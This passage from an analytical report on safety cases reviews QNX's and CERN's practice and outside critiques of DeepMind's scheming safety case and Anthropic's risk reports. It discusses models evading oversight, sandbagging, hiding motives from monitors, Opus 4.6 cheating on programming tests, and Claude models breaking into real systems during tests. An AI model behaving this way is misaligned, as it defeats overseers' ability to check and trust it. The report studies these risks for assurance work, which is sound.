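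For the 2018 certificate, QNX switched to eliminative argumentation and encouraged its engineers to record every doubt about the product's safety. This exposed more than twenty problems that the company had previously missed, some in its procedures and some in the product. Engineers fixed the trivial ones immediately. Others required slower changes to how the company worked, and led QNX to send thirteen "concession requests" to its certification body, TÜV Rheinland. In each request, the company admitted that it was not fully following part of the road-vehicle standard and explained how it would correct this.

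One problem involved static analysis, in which a program checks code for likely errors without running it. QNX required programmers to publish the results whenever they submitted a code change for review. While preparing the earlier safety cases, the company always asked programmers whether they were following this rule. They said they were, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported this.

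In 2018 the question changed to whether anyone could think of a time when programmers had not followed the rule. Some said they could, and that it had bothered them for some time. Programmers always published the results with their first submission, but if a reviewer asked for changes, they didn't always publish new results with the revised code. Those who had noticed this had thought it too small to report as a safety concern, and nobody had given them another chance to mention it.

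Both sets of answers were honest. The programmers generally followed the rule, and auditors can easily miss an occasional lapse. For instance, if 5% of code changes broke the rule, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have a 36% chance (0.95^20) of finding no violations.

Hobbs gives two other examples. QNX regularly sends customers a document about bugs that might affect safety. When engineers questioned whether it always went out on time, they found that it sometimes didn't. They also questioned the company's fault injection tests, which deliberately introduce errors to see how the system responds. The company had run the tests, but the artificial errors were not truly representative of random errors in real use, so the tests were weak evidence for the claim.

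### Whether the question made the difference

Auditors had approved six safety cases without finding these problems, so some of their confidence that QNX was following the standard was unwarranted. It is less clear that they were overconfident about the product's safety. Hobbs says the lapse in static analysis might not be important in itself, and he doesn't report that any of the problems had harmed anyone or were likely to.

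Hobbs credits the new method, but QNX had no comparison group. The engineers may have tried harder because the method was new, or the company may have assigned people who noticed things their predecessors had stopped seeing. The product and the company also changed between 2016 and 2018, so some problems might have been recent. Hobbs also doesn't say how many problems each earlier safety case uncovered. If each found twenty too, the 2018 result would be unremarkable.

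This is also one company's account of its own success. Hobbs later recommended the method with Jeff Joyce and Simon Diemert of Critical Systems Labs, a consultancy that specialises in safety cases. In *Driving the Development Process from the Safety Case* (2024), the three say that in industries from cars to nuclear power they have seen the benefits of starting safety cases early, especially with eliminative argumentation. They may well be right, but someone with no stake in the method should check.

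The static analysis example is more convincing than the total because some of these explanations don't fit it. The programmers already knew about the lapse, so finding it took no new expertise or further study of the code. Nobody had asked them a question that would reveal it. Six rounds of asking whether they followed the rule had failed to bring it out, though a casual conversation might have done so just as well.

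Whether engineers were looking for reasons the system was safe or unsafe explains the result better than the amount of detail does. The earlier safety cases each presented the argument in two versions, one of which let engineers express their doubts as numbers, but engineers can't assign a probability to a doubt that nobody has mentioned. In 2018 QNX found more than twenty missed problems with only one version, which Hobbs says was significantly less work. That version was probably more detailed in one respect, however, because the method adds a layer of doubts beneath each claim. Perhaps detail is more useful when people are looking for reasons the system might be unsafe, as proposals for countercases in AI also suggest.

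A company could test this by giving two similar teams the same product and the same number of days. One team would look for evidence that each claim was true, and the other would look for ways it could be false. If the second team found many more confirmed problems, effort and novelty would be much less plausible explanations, particularly if both teams were new to the product.

### Doubts about the Large Hadron Collider

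Searching for doubts can also confirm that the original engineers did their job well. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) applied eliminative argumentation to the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from damage by its own particle beams. The collider was already running. Three engineers from Critical Systems Labs and a doctoral student built the argument from public documents. They also drew on what the company had learned between 2009 and 2012, when it audited parts of the system for CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider. The safety case took about 92 working days, including reviews by colleagues, and contained 105 doubts.

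Three senior experts from CERN then checked the list. They considered 104 of the doubts relevant, but public documents already dealt with 94 of those at least partly. The other ten were missing from the documents the team had used. Viger and colleagues count these ten as a success for the method, but CERN may have dealt with them in internal documents, so the study doesn't show that CERN had overlooked anything.

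Viger and colleagues also calculate that they identified 94% of the relevant doubts, 102 out of 108. The other six are those CERN's experts pointed out while reviewing the team's work. The true share could be much lower than 94%, because the experts did not make their own list first, and people who look at an incomplete list tend to overlook what is missing, as the experiments with fault trees showed. In Greenwell and colleagues' study, where neither reader started from the other's notes, each found many flaws that the other had missed.

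The team was also unlikely to discover the kind of worry that QNX's programmers had kept to themselves, because people rarely write such worries down in public documents. Habli and colleagues want researchers to study how much safety cases work by improving engineers' understanding of their own systems, a benefit that automation might remove. An outside team, or an AI model that generates doubts from a document, can point out gaps in the written argument. To learn where practice differs from the document, an assessor would have to ask the people who do the work, preferably one at a time and before they have seen anyone else's list of doubts.

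## Outside reviews of AI developers' safety arguments

Since 2025, outside specialists have reviewed several safety arguments for AI models that companies were already using. They mostly agreed that the risk was low, but often found that the written argument didn't justify the confidence expressed in its conclusion.

### Who asks for a written argument

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, in September 2023. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for duties that the policy might later impose. The report argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* made a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and the company published broader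 Risk Reports in February and August. The August report described the situation as of 15 July, a month before publication. An outsider can't easily tell how much such an argument influenced a decision to deploy and how much the company wrote it to explain one already made.

These risk reports share the name of Redwood Research's proposed alternative to safety cases, but they still mainly present one side. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* organises its section on misaligned models around eight claims, all supporting the conclusion that the risk is low, and lists four limitations near the end.

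Developers who sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must also justify to regulators in writing why the risks of their most advanced models are acceptable, and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, but it doesn't require a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

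### DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The safety case covered the company's internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro and was an inability argument with two main steps.

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model (one with aims its developers did not intend) would need both *stealth* equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness*.
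- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly in tests of both.

Stealth is the ability to get around human oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it.

The second step has two parallel lines of argument, since lacking either ability would be enough. But both lines depend on the first step. Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a model needs both abilities, and 90% confident that Gemini lacks each one. If all these doubts are independent, her confidence in the whole argument is

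0.8 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.79

Perfect tests would raise this only to 0.80. DeepMind described its tests in detail but gave much less support for the first step.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, reports what six outside reviewers led by Stephen Barrett found after about four person-months of work. They had little contact with DeepMind. To counter the authors' confirmation bias, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

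The reviewers found that some of the evidence for the first step was weaker than its labels suggested. DeepMind claimed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and described its evidence for this as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found only a short paragraph reasoning that companies' oversight of their employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled saboteurs, with no formal threat model or worked example. For the claim about situational awareness, DeepMind cited "expert consensus" and two sources. The reviewers thought these showed at most that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety. An assessor who relied on the labels alone would have been more confident in the first step than the evidence justified.

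The diagram of the argument also makes a stronger claim than the text. The abstract describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming, but the top claim in the diagram is that it "could not" cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately broadened the claim beyond scheming, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Even so, someone who read only the diagram would miss the doubt expressed by "almost" in the abstract.

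### Two counterexamples and an undefined term

The reviewers looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm without being especially stealthy. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the British economy alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

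Both were accidents at other companies, but they show that one harmful change can pass ordinary checks and do great damage before anyone stops it. A misaligned model with access to an important system might therefore need to go unnoticed only briefly to do similar damage.

The reviewers' two examples, CrowdStrike's outage and Knight Capital's loss, disprove DeepMind's claim only if they count as "severe harm", which the safety case does not define. The reviewers drew on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale to set their own threshold of a single incident causing more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike's outage meets this threshold, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half the required amount. Another DeepMind paper reserves the term for incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and both examples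 may fall short of that definition.

The reviewers could not tell what "internal deployment" covered either. The term might mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. They also didn't know whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools and long-term memory that employees might give it. One more page in the safety case could have answered these questions, and it would have been more useful than another set of tests.

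### Strong tests of a narrow claim

For each set of tests, the reviewers asked whether the results were more likely if a claim was true than if it was false. They answered in words, on a scale from strong, moderate and weak support to evidence against the claim.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
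| It lacks that level of stealth in deployment | Weak |
| It doesn't reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that the tests measured | Moderate |
| It lacks basic situational awareness in deployment | Weak |

The support weakens each time the argument moves from the test to the real world. DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly in tests), and sandbagging would undermine both lines of argument. The stealth tests were also not fully independent of one another, so an assessor who was impressed by how many Gemini had failed would have overestimated the evidence.

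These ratings are judgements by two reviewers who were looking for faults. The reviewers found the exercise valuable but said its results were "not directly useful". They refused to give numbers because they thought any would be highly subjective.

Some of the reviewers' other objections matter less. They complained that the safety case broke the rules of a particular notation, partly because one step used "or", although an argument of that form can be valid. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped devise the method the team used to judge the case.

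### How the review used the structure

The reviewers called DeepMind's argument more explicit than most companies' public justifications for deployment. They could dispute the step about stealth because DeepMind had stated it as a separate claim. In this respect, the review supports the advocates' case for structured arguments.

Before the structured analysis began, each reviewer read the paper alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, these notes contained many of the later criticisms, and the more experienced reviewers noticed more. At the end of the project, the team looked back at the notes and found a few significant doubts that it had never followed up. One was that a model might be able to scheme partially, while the safety case treated the ability to scheme as something a model either has or lacks.

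DeepMind itself listed defeaters that it called important, but still expected the safety case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. It gave no level of confidence in the top claim beyond "almost certainly", so nobody can measure how far its confidence exceeded the evidence.

It is also unclear whether anyone relied on the safety case. The public summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but a later DeepMind policy calls the company's approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers listed 14 possible purposes for publishing the case, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which is too strict if DeepMind meant it only as research.

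### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has had far more access to Anthropic's arguments than Barrett's team had to DeepMind's. It has read unredacted drafts and asked the company for unpublished evidence. The table compares the conclusions in four of its reviews.

| METR's review | Subject | Anthropic's estimate of the risk | METR's view of that estimate | METR's main objection |
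|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not fully negligible | Agreed | The models might hide bad motives without writing about them |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, partly because of the model's record in public use | The model might behave well because it recognises tests |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Very low | Agreed, but relied on outside evidence | Anthropic's evidence was inadequate |
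| November 2026 | Automated research by the models of July 2026 | Low | Agreed | The models might have crossed an early warning threshold |

METR and Anthropic therefore described the size of the risk in similar terms, but disagreed more about how much the written arguments had established.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that sabotage by Opus 4 was unlikely through any of the nine routes Anthropic had considered. But it warned that some conclusions about the model's motives, and about how reliably monitoring would catch misbehaviour, "may be overconfident". Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. METR thought deciding to conceal a bad motive might be a simple task, which the model could learn to do without writing anything down.

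METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including several about the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Training that penalises suspicious reasoning could teach a model to hide it. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Here, asking for more detail reduced unwarranted confidence, because an assessor who read only the first answer would have missed the problem.

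Other details added little support. Anthropic cited how easily people could trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that the model was unreliable at complex tasks. METR considered this very weak evidence, since a capable model can also be easy to trick. It also complained that Anthropic didn't say which evidence mattered most. Readers who can't tell which evidence is essential may be persuaded by the amount of evidence rather than its strength.

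Anthropic responded to many of the criticisms. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems, and the published version listed 9 and 3. Some of the problems in the published version were new, so Anthropic dealt with more than the 11 problems by which the total fell.

### Confidence that came from outside the argument

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined four central claims about Opus 4.6. METR agreed or mostly agreed with three but was uncertain about the other, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous aims from Anthropic's tests. Many of those tests used artificial situations that METR expected models to recognise. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the tests hadn't caught. On one set of long programming tasks, for example, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of its attempts.

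METR still accepted the overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if people hadn't already been using the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its abilities. A quiet few weeks is only modest evidence about a rare catastrophe. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that the model is dangerous, and a 30% chance that a dangerous model would have caused a visible incident by now. After weeks with no incident, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

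(0.02 × 0.7) / (0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98) = 1.4%

The lack of demonstrations is stronger evidence about the model's abilities, because many users would have been trying to find out what it could do. But neither kind of evidence exists before deployment, so METR's agreement in March doesn't show that the written argument alone would have justified releasing the model.

The gap was larger in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The danger was that a model could do scientific research without people, including research on making AI more powerful. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of Anthropic's usual tests for them to rule out this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if its tools improved modestly. Anthropic reported that none thought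 so.

METR found several reasons to give this result little weight. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so the survey would still have produced a unanimous "Unlikely" if all 16 employees had put the probability at 40%. The survey also included a statement that Anthropic would use it to help rule a high level of risk in or out, and the heading above the main question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

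Five employees had at first given other answers. Three thought such a replacement was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their answers but didn't ask the same of employees whose answers were reassuring. The company then counted one missing answer as a negative one, according to METR's (2026) summary of its original review. METR also overlooked this, and its March review stated that all five had changed their answers.

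METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research, and because nobody had credibly reported the model doing so after months of public use. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. This is the best-documented case of an AI developer expressing more confidence than its written argument supported. The cause was too little evidence, not excessive detail. METR wanted finer-grained answers, more respondents and an extra step explaining why AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

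METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) returned to the subject in November with much more access to unpublished data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a disagreement can matter even when both sides agree on the level of risk, because developers set these thresholds to prepare before the danger becomes serious.

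METR has not been fully independent in this work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it made no redactions and they changed no conclusions. Anthropic had the same power over the reviews in March and May. Because readers never see vetoed reviews, the published ones could give too favourable a picture. But during the March and May reviews, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide.

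### Arguments that later evidence tested

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) also covered chemical and biological weapons, in sections that METR did not review. The company rated the risk very low, then raised its rating to low in August after discovering that a safeguard had not been working.

Anthropic used filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had vetted them, often with checks too weak to stop even the less capable attackers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records that would have alerted Anthropic.

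The February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, a weakness similar to that of the fault trees with missing branches. More detail about the filters on other platforms would not have corrected it, but a more complete list of the places where people used the models might have.

Anthropic later used a model to search the contractors' messages, and it flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Employees read the remaining 62 and a sample of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The February assessment was overconfident by Anthropic's own later judgement, although no known harm followed. The company also said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained undiscovered.

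In the same August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but recent incidents in tests of hacking ability had made it less certain. This resembles the correction Ord and colleagues recommend, because the company allowed for the possibility that its argument was wrong. Anthropic also had one of its own models review a draft of the report. According to that review, the decision was controversial inside the company, and one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".

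In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) argues that Anthropic should have put the risk no lower than this even if every claim in its argument had been convincing, because its whole way of thinking about the problem might be wrong. He particularly disputes the claim that its threat models are sufficient. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely. He replies that explaining away eight dangers the company has thought of is little evidence about a danger it hasn't. He is nevertheless grateful for Anthropic's report, which he thinks revealed many problems the company could have kept quiet about.

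Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only after it noticed in August, while gathering records to share with METR, that the search had missed some.

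That fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Neither Anthropic's report on the model nor METR's review in March could take it into account, because it went unnoticed for about seven months. That delay makes a record without known incidents less reassuring. The incident doesn't prove that the model had dangerous aims, since the model had been told that the targets weren't real.

OpenAI had assumed its evaluation agents were isolated, but in July 2026 that isolation failed too, and the agents broke into another company's systems. It is unclear whether any published safety argument had relied on that isolation.

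Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified a passage about its monitoring system. Red-teamers, people assigned to attack the system to find its flaws, had tested one key component, not the whole system. Until then, readers could have thought the evidence was stronger than it was.

### Safety that begins before the tests

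Testing a finished model could not have revealed that the filters were off on the contractors' platforms. Feakins and colleagues, the safety engineers who found a missing argument in the template for cyberattacks, object that most work on AI safety cases concentrates on the decision to deploy and treats a model as safe because its developer couldn't find anything wrong with it at the end of development. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout their design. Engineers test what happens when an engine hits a bird, but the test is only one part of the argument that the engine is safe.

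For an AI model, the earlier decisions might include removing information about weapons from the training data, or rejecting a design whose reasoning people can't read. After deployment, the company would keep checking that its safeguards worked. Feakins and colleagues think a more dangerous model needs a better-run organisation around it, and they criticise a suggestion by researchers at the AI Security Institute that arguments about an organisation's culture suit only less capable systems. Barrett's team reached a similar conclusion about DeepMind's safety case, which contained almost nothing about how the company managed its work.

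Feakins and colleagues also question whether AI safety cases deserve the reputation that safety cases have in other industries. If AI developers copy the format without the work that normally goes with it, any success elsewhere is no reason to trust the result. This is a fair warning to assessors who find a familiar diagram reassuring. But managing risk throughout a model's life would make safety cases longer, so this criticism supports adding the right kind of detail.

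### Gaps and overconfidence

Finding a gap in a safety argument doesn't establish that anyone was overconfident. One executive who read DeepMind's safety case might have noticed the weak first step and discounted it, while another might have accepted the whole argument because the tests looked thorough. No one published what decision-makers believed before and after reading any of these arguments, so the reviews can't show whether detail changed their minds.

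Agreement between a reviewer and a developer doesn't show whether confidence is warranted, because they may use the same words for different levels of risk. METR and Anthropic both used the phrase "very low", but one could have meant a chance of one in a thousand and the other a chance of one in a million.

Catastrophes are too rare to show whose estimate was right, but forecasts of smaller, more frequent events would be easier to check. In its first review, METR recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance, partly to see how accurate its expectations were. The company could do the same for its safeguards. Before each report, it could write down the probability that within six months it would discover a disabled filter, or a test with accidental internet access. After several reports, an assessor could compare those probabilities with what happened.

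## Proposals for red-teaming AI safety arguments

Most of the outside reviews appeared after people were using the models. Several researchers propose red-teaming safety arguments earlier, while the developer can still delay the release or change the system. Red-teamers usually look for flaws in a system, but they can also look for flaws in the argument that it is safe. Researchers have proposed several ways of doing this but have tested almost none of them on real assessors.

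### Countercases

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, make the search for defeaters a compulsory part of writing a safety case, just as the search for hazards is in engineering a dangerous system. An assessor should accept the top claim only when the safety case's authors have dealt with every doubt they know of, and no credible doubt remains that would change her decision. Small doubts can remain if someone has examined and accepted them. Bloomfield and Rushby intend this partly as a remedy for confirmation bias.

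They also want authors to ask how well each piece of evidence separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss compares the probability of the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if the claim is false:

weight = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

Suppose the imaginary model M scores badly on its hacking exercises. A model that can't find security flaws would score badly 95% of the time, and a model that can would score badly 20% of the time, perhaps because of clumsy prompts. The weight is 0.75 / 1.15, or 0.65. A critic then discovers that the testers never installed a program the exercises require, so even a skilled model would have scored badly 90% of the time. The weight drops to 0.05 / 1.85, or 0.03, although M's score hasn't changed. Bloomfield and Rushby don't recommend using numbers in most cases, because they think asking the question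 and answering "low" or "high" provides most of the benefit.

A *countercase* goes further: it is a structured argument that the system is not safe enough, or that the safety case fails. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team write it. That team can start by turning each of the developer's claims into a doubt. Clymer and colleagues list the standard steps of an inability argument, and a countercase against M might answer them as follows.

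| Step in the developer's argument | Claim in the countercase | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have found the ways a criminal could use M | Criminals will find better ones, for example by connecting M to other software | A comparison of the testers' time, money and skill with a criminal gang's |
| If M fails the test tasks, it can't carry out those attacks | M had to do the tasks alone, but a criminal could do the hardest part himself | A trial in which people and M attempt the tasks together |
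| M fails even after extra training on the tasks | The extra training used too few examples | More examples, to see whether the scores rise |
| M will remain incapable while people are using it | New tools will make it a better hacker within months | A fresh test whenever a new tool appears |

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a countercase needs only one strong defeater. That is enough to show that the safety case fails. To show that M is dangerous, critics have to make a whole attack plausible from beginning to end, which is much harder. For example, finding that there were too few training examples would defeat the developer's argument without proving that M can hack anything. A regulator who puts the burden of proof on the developer needs only the easier result, but she should know which of the two the critics have shown.

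When Bloomfield and Rushby proposed countercases, they said the usefulness of the method had yet to be evaluated. The best evidence for the general idea probably comes from QNX, whose engineers found more than twenty previously missed problems once the company asked for doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby also note that a fully independent team may build an argument so different from the original that its objections are irrelevant. The developer can then answer many such objections, add the answers to the safety case, and appear to have passed a rigorous review.

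Authors can also challenge their own safety arguments. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, has them look for serious challenges each time they divide a claim into smaller ones, before going on. Independent reviewers examine the argument later. His example is an insulin pump whose hazard list contains low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. When the authors challenge the list, they find a report of allergic reactions to the pump's materials and add a fourth hazard. People overlook this kind of missing branch in fault trees.

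They then argue that the list is complete because experienced people followed a rigorous process and others reviewed the result. This is less reassuring, because they could have said the same when the list was still missing a hazard. Hawkins also requires the people who use the pump to report new hazards, which is a better safeguard. He wants authors to record the challenges they have answered, because the record gives readers confidence that someone has counteracted confirmation bias. He thinks that even a search that finds no significant challenges builds confidence. It should if the authors searched hard, but readers can't tell from the record whether they did. The pump is a simplified illustration, and Hawkins leaves it to later work to find out whether the method succeeds on real systems.

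### Putting the system on trial

People who critique their own safety arguments still want those arguments to succeed. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed a stricter division of labour for AI, in which outside experts would write a "risk case" for regulators to read alongside every safety case, in effect putting the AI system "on trial". These risk cases would counter safety cases rather than replace them, as Haddon-Cave's "Risk Cases" would have done. The two sides would exchange several rounds of argument and meet in person. Clymer and colleagues modelled this process on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, where outside experts debate and vote, often with members of the public taking part. Regulators would pay for competent red teams, so that at least as much expert effort went into the case for danger as into the case for safety.

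The proposal is meant to catch omissions, which an opponent has a reason to look for. Clymer and colleagues draw on Leveson's point that safety arguments often leave out important threats and that evaluators may not notice.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, also compare the process to a trial. They accept that developers will argue for the conclusion they want, and expect critics with the opposite aim to cancel out much of the bias. They propose three rounds of criticism, with repairs after each. The people who wrote the safety case would go first, partly by imagining that it has failed and asking why, followed by colleagues who hadn't worked on it and then outsiders. As evidence, they cite an outside review of a missile defence system, which found that the system could launch a missile by accident. A participant credited this partly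 to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

That example is encouraging, but it is only one. Opposite biases also cancel out only if the two sides are evenly matched, and a company with fifty engineers and all the data has a large advantage over three outsiders who have only a written document. A weak opponent could be worse than none, because a regulator who hears a weak case for danger may conclude that nobody could make a better one, when she might otherwise have kept wondering whether the system was safe. Clymer and colleagues' demand for equal effort is therefore the most important part of their proposal, though it is probably also the first part that a government would cut.

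### Listing the hazards first

Reviewers could protect themselves with less effort by changing the order of their work. Experiments with fault trees suggest that an assessor who has seen a developer's list of hazards will have trouble thinking of what is missing. She could instead start from a plain description of the AI system and its users, and write down every way it might cause harm and every point where an argument for its safety would probably be weak, before opening the safety case. The managers in Dubé-Rioux and Russo's study became less biased when they had to think of further causes themselves. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did something similar when they wrote down their doubts separately before the structured analysis, though they had already read the paper.

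Two separate lists also give her a rough measure of completeness, by the same reasoning as with Greenwell and colleagues' two readers. Suppose she lists 20 hazards, the developer lists 30, and 15 appear on both. The developer has found three-quarters of hers. If it has found three-quarters of all the hazards, the total is

30 / 0.75 = 40

The two lists together contain 35 hazards, so about five are on neither. If she had read the developer's list first, she might have added one or two and concluded that the list was nearly complete.

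The estimate is likely to be too optimistic, because everyone thinks of some well-known hazards. If the assessor and the developer learned about AI risk from the same few papers, or put the same question to the same AI model, their lists will match closely and have the same gaps. The assessor would then be more confident than if she had never made a list. No one seems to have tested the procedure on people who assess safety cases, although it would take each of them perhaps an afternoon.

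### Putting numbers on the doubts

A red team can easily raise more doubts than a developer has time to investigate. Barrett and colleagues would start with those that are likely to be right, easy to check and damaging to the argument. This requires estimating how likely each doubt is to be right.

Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. For experts, they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, told to answer as economists, policy analysts and so on. The copies went through up to five rounds, stopping early if their answers were close enough together. Barrett and colleagues first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters,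 which Barrett and colleagues attribute to its less extreme probabilities. But good calibration isn't enough, since the imaginary assessor A was perfectly calibrated and still couldn't tell a true claim from a false one.

The panel then judged eight defeaters from Goemans and colleagues' template for safety arguments about cyberattacks. It gave 19% to the defeater that a model might scheme to resist the extra training testers use to bring out its abilities, and between 62% and 73% to each of the other seven.

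| Doubt about the safety case | Panel's estimate that it is right |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data could undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks may grow faster than monitoring can follow | 71% |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |

These numbers are too close together for a developer to know where to start. Some of the doubts are also too vague to have a probability. Serious attacks may stay undisclosed, so it is hard to know what the other 31% represents.

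Barrett and colleagues repeated the exercise ten times and got similar answers, which they count in its favour. Repeatability is useful if two regulators want to check each other's work, but the fifty experts are copies of one model, so running them again will repeat any mistake they share. An executive who read that "a panel of 50 experts" had put a risk at 19% would be badly misled. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding human experts, which would help.

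Another of their calculations discourages overconfidence. They took a small fragment of the cyber argument, with seven components that all had to hold, and asked how sure an assessor must be of each to be 95% sure of the whole fragment. The answer is about 99.3%, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. They doubt that anyone could honestly be that sure about, for example, whether executives would switch off a profitable model within a day. They conclude that the numbers are hard to trust, but that producing them can improve the safety case.

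They also recommend using pictures instead of text wherever possible to show executives how confident the authors are. One program for this method colours each claim according to the confidence in it. That will save executives time, but Haddon-Cave's complaint about false comfort came from looking at large, colourful diagrams. An executive who sees 40 green boxes and one red one may not realise that the whole argument depends on the red one.

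### A card for every doubt

Doubts can also get lost when someone raises one in a meeting, a colleague answers it, and a year later nobody remembers whether the answer was any good. *Defeater Cards* proposes a standard form for recording each doubt. It draws 16 requirements from 46 papers and groups them under six questions (who, what, when, where, why and how). In one example, the claim is that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the doubt is that it might meet sudden turbulence higher up. The card would record who raised the doubt and what they know about drones, which version of the drone it concerns, how the team answered it, what risk is left, and what would prompt the team to review it.

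This should suit AI, because an answer that is right for one version of a model may be wrong for the next. The cards would also record the doubts a team rejected and its reasons. An auditor could pick ten rejected doubts at random and check whether the reasons were good. She would learn more from this than from counting the doubts the team had resolved.

The evidence so far is two case studies in which the card's designers filled it in themselves. They leave studies of other users to later research. They warn that poor records make it easy to game an audit and project false confidence, but good-looking records can do that too, since a developer with 200 neatly completed cards would look very conscientious even if most of them covered trivial doubts.

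### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

None of these methods helps much if the person making the decision doesn't understand the result. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) therefore propose testing that person's understanding. The test would cover the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why the person faces that decision rather than another. For each of these, the decision-maker would have to reason about it, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and say how it might need revising.

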